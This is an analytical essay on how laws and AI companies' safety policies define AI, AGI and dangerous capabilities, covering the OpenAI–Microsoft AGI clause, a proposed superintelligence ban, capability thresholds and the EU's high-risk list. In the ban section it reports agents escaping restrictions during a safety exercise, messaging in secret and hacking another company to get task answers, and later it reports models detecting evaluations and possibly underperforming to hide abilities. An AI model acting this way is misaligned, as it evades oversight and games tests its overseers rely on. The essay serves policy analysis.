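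The EU's AI Act defines an AI system without comparing it to people. The definition covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy from human involvement and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A spam filter that learned from examples will still meet this definition after people stop thinking of sorting mail as a human task. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so coverage depends partly on how developers built the software.

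Other definitions apply once a machine equals or surpasses people. These tend to cover more systems over time, because machines improve much faster than people do. Such a definition may cover nothing when first written but include ordinary commercial products a few years later.

Small differences in wording determine how soon that happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. A 2025 Senate bill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across *most* cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50's summary. That bill would create a Pentagon committee to study AGI, so a vague definition would do little harm. Another 2025 bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*,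 would have a federal programme assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match human cognition across most domains and perhaps modify themselves to escape control.

"Most" is hard to apply because there is no official list of cognitive tasks. Someone who counts translation as one task will get a different result from someone who counts each language pair separately. The bills' summaries also leave open whether a machine has to beat an average adult or a specialist.

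### Defining the risk instead

Schuett sets six requirements for a legal definition. It should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, precise enough to give a clear answer, understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. He concludes that existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of these requirements.

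He therefore advises lawmakers not to use the term AI to define a law's scope. They should decide which risk they want to reduce and then name its main causes. These may be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment. A law on facial recognition would apply whether or not the software counted as intelligent.

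A simple scoring formula is a good test of this advice. Suppose a welfare office gives each claimant three points for moving house in the past year, two for irregular earnings and two for a missing form. Its computer stops the payments at five points. An official chose the numbers, and anyone could do the sum on paper. A family that has moved to find seasonal work scores five and cannot pay its rent.

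| Definition | Does it cover the formula? |
|---|---|
| Pentagon strategy, 2018 | Arguable, since judging a claim may take intelligence but adding points does not |
| US defence act for 2019 | Arguable, since the list includes techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task" |
| EU AI Act | No, because people wrote all the rules |
| A law on automated decisions to stop benefits | Yes |

If the office had used machine learning to derive the same points from old cases, the formula could count as an AI system under the EU's definition, even though every family would get the same result. The Act treats decisions about public benefits as a high-risk use, but its high-risk rules apply only to software that meets the definition of AI.

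Australia's Robodebt scheme did this kind of damage with a formula. It averaged people's annual income across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. The scheme wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom had incomes that varied during the year.

Two arguments favor leaving such formulas out of an AI law. A court can read the welfare office's rule and strike it down, whereas nobody may be able to explain why a trained model rejected a claim. A law on every automated decision would also cover a computer that correctly applies the pension age. These are good reasons to impose different duties, such as testing learned software and publishing written rules, but weaker reasons to give the family no protection against a written rule.

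The example supports only part of Schuett's proposal. A definition based on the application covers the formula, but definitions based on reinforcement learning or physical interaction would not. His method depends on lawmakers knowing what causes the harm, which is easier when benefits have been stopped than when the danger is one nobody has seen yet.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

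OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The clause was meant to prevent one company from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone's benefit. TechRadar calls the clause a "rather vague trigger" that only OpenAI could activate.

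If "most" in the charter's definition refers to the value of the work, software could meet the definition and later fail it without losing any ability. Suppose all the work in an economy is worth $100, and software becomes better than people at tasks worth $55, so it meets the definition. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 80%, to $11, while the other $45 of work keeps its price. The software now outperforms people at only about 20% of the work by value ($11 out of $56), so it no longer meets the definition.

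The two companies also had opposite interests in the answer. OpenAI could free itself from its obligations by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would then lose valuable rights. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

By then they had reportedly agreed on a financial test. The threshold was roughly $100 billion in profit, according to a history of the clause on the blog monkfrom.earth, which says the news emerged in December 2024. Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor guide to how intelligent a model is. A mediocre model might reach $100 billion if it had a billion loyal customers, and a brilliant one kept for research would earn nothing. The test was closer to an entity-based trigger than to the charter's definition.

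The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products were extended through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, compute thresholds would apply to its models. The contract thus used dates and compute thresholds to settle several matters that AGI might once have decided.

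On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. On 27 April, they removed AGI from the terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

According to Resistbot's petition to Congress, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, OpenAI's president had declared by 10 September that the AGI era had begun. Under the original contract, that remark could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars, but after the April change it had no effect on what either company owed the other.

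The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure, so fear of the trigger may not explain every change. There is no public record of the panel deciding a case. Still, both parties had expert staff, good lawyers and access to the models, and they chose fixed dates over a test of intelligence. Legislators usually know less about the technology and can't renegotiate with everyone a law affects.

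### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The summary published with the announcement defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system that someone could easily modify to reach that level would also count.

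The introduced bill seems to set a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions add a second test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary's examples include "undermining the U.S. government", a much lower bar than overthrowing it.

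Today's public models match or beat most people at a broad range of tasks, including programming, mathematics and translation, so they would probably meet the definition in the summary. Whether they beat people in *most* domains depends on which domains are listed and which people they are compared with. No public model is known to be able to disempower humanity, and nobody could safely run a full test of that ability.

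The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more, and the table compares five of the six with current models.

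| Precursor trait | Do today's public models have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes, if automating parts of the work is enough |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, according to the sponsors |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends on how much help counts, and compared with what |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, if the ability is enough, since a chatbot can bluff in a card game |
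| Modifying its own functions | Yes, if rewriting its own instructions or tools counts, but less clearly if it must change its own parameters |

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. It bases this partly on a press release in which the bill's sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that "automate" doesn't need such a qualifier.

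A court could read the first trait more narrowly, to cover only models that can run the whole research process without people. Many current products would then lack that trait, but the ban would still cover them if they had any of the others. The ability to deceive is especially hard to avoid, because a model that understands what people believe can usually also mislead them. On the natural reading of these traits, the critics are right that the ban would cover leading public models.

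That may be what the sponsors want, at least for the most advanced systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. The sponsors also argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise.

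Some people inside the industry agree with the sponsors. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone who believes that would readily accept wrongly banning a useful product in order to stop a dangerous one.

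Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold the EU uses, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. But the reported provisions set no size threshold for the ban on precursor traits, and the sponsors' summary presents that ban as permanent. A powerful model might therefore still be illegal after the pause ended because it could deceive someone. The summary partly addresses this problem by having the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

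The uncertainty is more serious because people could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Reason notes that the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill bans possessing or funding a covered system as well as building one. Someone who had downloaded an open model might therefore commit a crime by keeping it. The US constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and a defendant would have a strong argument that the phrase "deceive humans" is too vague to do so.

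Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long urged Congress to create an AI agency, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent and unilateral ban goes too far. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, and Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that improves itself.

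### Leaving the decision to experts

Supporters of the bill answer the complaint about vagueness in Resistbot's petition, which cites computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's point that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. He also argues that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent.

The US Food and Drug Administration can apply the imprecise standard "safe and effective" because a manufacturer must submit evidence from trials before selling a drug. Officials consider one drug and one use at a time, and can check whether blood pressure falls or patients live longer. Manufacturers can also learn what to expect from the agency's past decisions.

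An expert body would have a harder job with superintelligence, because its members would first have to agree on what to measure. The OpenAI-Microsoft panel could have settled who made the decision, but under the charter's phrase it would still have had to choose the tasks, the people to compare against and the meaning of "most". It also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so the company could avoid a ruling by staying silent.

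The bill's licensing provisions are closer to drug law. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and need final approval before releasing it to the public. A vague standard can work there, since a company can ask first and the department can publish its reasons. The criminal ban is different because a developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it, when the developer already possesses it. If developers could report a forbidden trait and remove it under supervision without punishment, they would have less reason to avoid looking for it.

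Under the bill, a cabinet department would make the decisions, and a board of AI experts would only advise it. The department's interpretation of the law might change with the president and, since *Loper Bright*, would not automatically bind the courts.

Yampolskiy's second point better supports the bill's structure. If certainty will come too late, a law has to act on earlier signs, which is why the bill lists precursors. But experts can test whether a model breaks into a computer or helps a novice with a dangerous experiment without deciding whether it is more intelligent than a person. Congress could keep those traits in the bill, set a threshold for each and leave out the word "superintelligence".

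## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Leading AI companies already set separate thresholds for dangerous abilities such as these in policies they write themselves. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, but the companies still choose the thresholds.

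A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with a science degree make a known biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, or if the company cannot rule it out, the policy requires stronger safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and security measures to prevent anyone from copying the model's weights.

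Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold usually can't be applied until a model has been trained, but it treats a small model the same as a large one with the same capabilities. DeepSeek's R1 stayed below the EU's compute threshold, but its small training run would not have exempted it from a capability threshold.

### Current thresholds for biology and cyberattacks

The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

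| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon. CB-2: can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: enables novices to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
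| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

All three companies ask how much a model adds to what people could do anyway, so the answer depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If these baselines moved each year instead of staying fixed, every new model would pass because it would add little to what last year's models could do, even if those models were already dangerous.

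Anthropic describes CB-2 in the most detail. The test is whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities complete work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High level, and also during development at its Critical level, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic promises the same kinds of protections at both of its levels but applies them to a wider range of requests at CB-2.

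Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although hacking ability led to the company's best-known restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the first Mythos model from general release and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The policy did not require this. Anthropic also tests new models for hacking skills and limits what the public can do with them, so it has safeguards even without a threshold. But outsiders have no written standard for judging the company's decisions.

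OpenAI's models have moved quickly through the company's cyber thresholds. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then began planning as if each new model could reach the High level. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical, the top level. The framework therefore has no further cyber threshold to separate Astra from a much stronger successor.

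### Anthropic's biological thresholds since 2023

Anthropic's original policy sorted models and their protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2, and a model that could seriously help with catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3 protections. If those protections weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

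The first version of Anthropic's policy also had fairly mechanical rules for testing. The company was to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after three months of other improvements. It aimed to leave a sixfold margin before a model could reach a threshold. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests and the margin with an overall case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It made this change because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and because nobody could estimate the margin with confidence.

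Anthropic also disclosed its own lapses from that first year in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, and a company that tests a model this way may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher biological threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Two months later it reached the lower threshold. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company could no longer rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards. Better models caused this change, but poor measurement also affected the decision, because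 Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders and by employees working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of users were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards than by using a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable for novices, but the timing was awkward because the company loosened the requirement just as it began to apply.

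Since then, CB-1 has stopped distinguishing between Anthropic's stronger models. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the threshold, partly because it was more capable than Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model already treated the same way. Because the safeguards were in place, Anthropic considered it less important to find out whether Opus 5 had reached the threshold.

A threshold has not necessarily eroded just because every strong model meets it. Unlike the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, Anthropic's threshold still covers a model after better ones appear. Whether CB-1 now covers too many models depends on how many of them really have the ability it describes, which Anthropic does not know.

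### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ended the company's promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of what its rivals did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it cannot promise to do on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

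Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case to other companies and governments. It said the US government had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Some later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

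In the policy itself, Anthropic emphasizes competition most. It argues that if it stopped while others continued with weaker protections, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Competition and the cost of the later safeguards explain the change much better than the difficulty of measuring danger does. Doubt about whether a model is dangerous is no reason to give up a promise to pause, and in May 2025 Anthropic responded to the same kind of doubt by adding safeguards. But when doubt is enough to trigger a pause and the required safeguards may not exist, a company that keeps its promise risks falling behind rivals that keep going.

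Anthropic changed the higher threshold again on 26 May 2026, calling the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous wording centred on help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, a model met the threshold only if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development.

Two weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5. In the June system card, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, the company judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". There is a strong case that such a model would have met a threshold based on helping expert teams, but it is easier to argue that it falls short of one based on replacing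 the experts.

The new wording has some merit, because a threshold based on help alone could cover software that merely helps biologists find papers quickly. The rewording also made less practical difference than it might have, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 expanded biology safeguards anyway. Even so, the company bound by the threshold was able to redefine it as its models came close. A legislature can also amend a law under pressure, but the developer has no vote in that decision.

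### A series of modest improvements

Anthropic has since judged each new model to be below CB-2. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In November, the company judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold as well.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it was like consulting a world-leading one. Biologists gave a median of 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such different scores, the company would have trouble detecting a small real improvement.

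Another exercise used a harmless counterpart of the task, giving teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three consisted of general microbiologists, each with an expert in using language models. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

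That is close to CB-2's description of a model that makes up for missing specialists. But the specialists in the exercise were not among the world's few hundred best, and writing a plan is much easier than making something that works. Both differences support Anthropic's verdict. Reviewers also found that the model's output contained errors of scale, guessed figures and exaggerated claims about what its designs could do. People who knew enough to challenge the model often caught these mistakes, but others carried them forward.

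Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for the November model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 working on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

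Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these documents, agrees that Mythos 5.2 remains below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above. Anthropic has not published a cutoff score. It mostly compares each model with the previous one, finds a modest improvement and keeps the same verdict. A series of such improvements could produce a model far more capable than Mythos 5 without any single one looking large enough to cross the threshold. A fixed score would prevent that, but Anthropic gave up fixed scores in 2024 for reasons that still hold.

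Outsiders have limited power to correct the company. The chief executive and another designated officer make the final judgement on its risk reports. An independent review is required only if a report omits important information and covers a model past a separate threshold for automated AI research. In other cases, a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one.

### Why test scores are poor evidence

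A fixed test stops being useful once most new models pass it. ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, shows how quickly this can happen. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, but in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A safety policy that attached duties to a score of 50% would have covered no model in spring but the leading ones by winter.

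The same has happened in biology, where Anthropic marks certain test scores in advance as "notable". Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of practical virology questions with images, where the mark is the human expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where the mark is 0.80. In a task to design RNA sequences from limited data, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people. In one remaining test, a model must design DNA that evades the safety checks of companies that manufacture it to order. Opus 5 evaded at least one check for seven of ten disease agents, but even the lower level of concern requires all ten.

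These scores no longer support a claim that a model is harmless, but they don't prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic doubts that differences between models on the DNA test would translate into differences in real evasion. A person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a quiz doesn't measure.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. A model that does so might behave more safely than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. In its policy, Anthropic expects AI increasingly to have "the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs than before that the model had detected it was being evaluated.

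Tests of whether a model can help someone build weapons can underestimate it, because a model with safety training refuses to help and gets a low score for an ability it may have. Anthropic runs many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. Even this version sometimes refuses or performs poorly on tasks that look dangerous, though the company thinks this happens too rarely to change its conclusions.

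The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to watch some of them work with it. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

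About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

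The trial's result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, even though such models already did well on virology questions. It suggests that Anthropic may have been overcautious about Opus 4, a model of the same generation. But the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect even a doubling of the chance of finishing. A doubling would matter a great deal if it applied to everyone with a biology degree who wanted to do harm.

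The trial also shows why companies fall back on quick tests. Slow studies provide the best evidence, but their results describe models that people have already replaced. When the trial's results appeared in February 2026, its models were out of date, and Mythos arrived two months later. Anthropic had the same complaint about a laboratory trial it supported.

A threshold can therefore describe the right danger and still fail because nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. When in doubt, companies can err on the side of caution and treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. But as more models score near the maximum on the tests, the doubt extends to nearly every strong model, and the policy becomes a general rule for frontier models.

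### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Even when a model clearly crosses a threshold, what the company must do may depend on its competitors. In April 2025, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was looser in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

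In its risk reports, Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models create. If this argument is a major reason for going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, the company must describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public. Its board and the oversight trust must then approve the report.

Anthropic also promises that if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safety measures, it will delay its own models until their protections are good enough. This applies only to models past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic found that a model had reached CB-2, it would apply safeguards, but it has not specifically promised to delay the model.

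Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has none make some sense. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and company B offers a capable one without safeguards. Perhaps 95 of them will find it, so company A's safeguards stop only the other five. If those safeguards also turn away thousands of honest biologists, A has a case for relaxing them.

B can then make the same argument about A. Each company can truthfully say that its own safeguards would prevent little harm, even though both companies' safeguards together could prevent nearly all of it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should prevent a race to the bottom if it judges the rival's safeguards correctly, but it has a commercial reason to underrate them.

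A law can avoid this problem because it binds competitors too, at least within one country. Anthropic draws the same conclusion, and its policy recommends that outside bodies decide which frontier developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. The weakness arises because the policies are voluntary, so a function-based promise by a single company would have it as well.

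### Harm without delegated authority

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a model can help someone cause harm even when that person delegates nothing to it. For example, a man with a chemistry degree might ask a chatbot how to make a toxin, and it explains where his method goes wrong. He then buys the materials, makes the toxin and releases it himself. The chatbot has only given advice. It has not made a decision about anyone, selected a target or carried out an action, but he might have failed without its help.

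A trigger based on delegated authority, such as the Pentagon's, would miss this case. A broader function, such as answering scientific questions, would cover the chatbot but also every homework helper. Naming weapon-making as the regulated use would not help either, because the duty to file an impact assessment would fall on the man with the toxin, who is already breaking the law and would not comply.

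The duty has to fall on the developer and apply before anyone tries to misuse the model. A pathogen released once can spread around the world, so waiting to learn from the first incident could result in intolerable harm. The developer can't know who will misuse its model, but it can try to find out what a malicious person could do with it.

The argument applies less fully to cyberattacks. A model that explains a software flaw is giving advice, but one that breaks into a network on its own is using authority that someone gave it. Developers could set rules for the second use, such as limits on which systems an agent may connect to. Criminals would ignore those limits where they could, so developers would still have to work out in advance which models are capable enough to need them.

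Supporters of function-based rules can reply that access and use are what matter, even for biology. Anthropic's practice offers some support for this view. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Anthropic therefore manages the risk from the same ability by controlling who may use it and for what.

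Monitoring how people use a model can also catch misuse that no test would predict. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the company also stopped attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance. A capability test could have shown that such misuse was possible, but only monitoring could identify the people doing it. The case also shows a limit of vetting, since a scientist is the sort of person who might qualify for freer access.

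Controls on use have to be accurate and switched on. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many legitimate requests. Anthropic still barred work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either medicine or weapons. A week later, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported that the filters had not covered exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic had assessed its models in that period and knew that safeguards were due, so the failure was in applying the safeguards, not in the threshold.

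Access controls are most of what the thresholds trigger, and these failures do not show that the controls are the wrong tool. A company must still decide which models need them. If it applied them to every chatbot, however weak, a school would have to verify its pupils before a simple biology tutor could explain how viruses enter cells. A capability threshold exempts the tutor and covers the model that could guide someone through the laboratory work.

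Access controls also stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer suspend users' accounts or see what they ask. The developer has to decide before publication whether the model is too dangerous to release that way. Nobody has used the model at that point, so the main evidence is an uncertain test of what it can do.

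## The EU's list of high-risk uses

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended use, such as choosing whom to hire or deciding who gets a loan, rather than by how capable they are. The duties for a given use are the same for a small statistical model as for the most advanced language model. Among other things, the company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

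A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside inspection, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The table draws on artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the list, *Annex III*, and on the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

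| Area | A high-risk use | A nearby use that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance | Confirming that someone is who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the water supply | Software that only makes the network cheaper to run, if its failure endangers nobody |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a university | Sorting applications by the level applied for |
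| Employment | Filtering job applications | Helping a candidate tailor a CV |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence for the police | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration | Helping officials examine asylum claims | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge apply the law to a case | Organising the logistics of an election campaign |

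### Purpose as the supplier describes it

Under the Act, the provider is the company that supplies a system under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends for it, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Regulators can check this fairly easily, because a company that sells hiring software has to tell customers that it helps with hiring. They can also check it before anyone has used the software.

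A provider that sells software that ranks job applicants might try to avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding hiring uses in its terms of service. The European Commission would not accept this if the provider's examples or marketing promoted hiring. It also proposes that if a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses should count as part of the assistant's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

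This rule makes a function-based trigger depend partly on sophistication, because what is feasible depends on what the assistant can do. A chatbot that could barely summarise a CV in 2022 was poorly suited to screening job applicants. Its successor might become high-risk because it does the job well, even if the company has not changed its advertising.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

Some software has a purpose on the list but does only clerical work. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions:

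- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is a tool that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading.
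- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions an official will need to decide a benefits claim.

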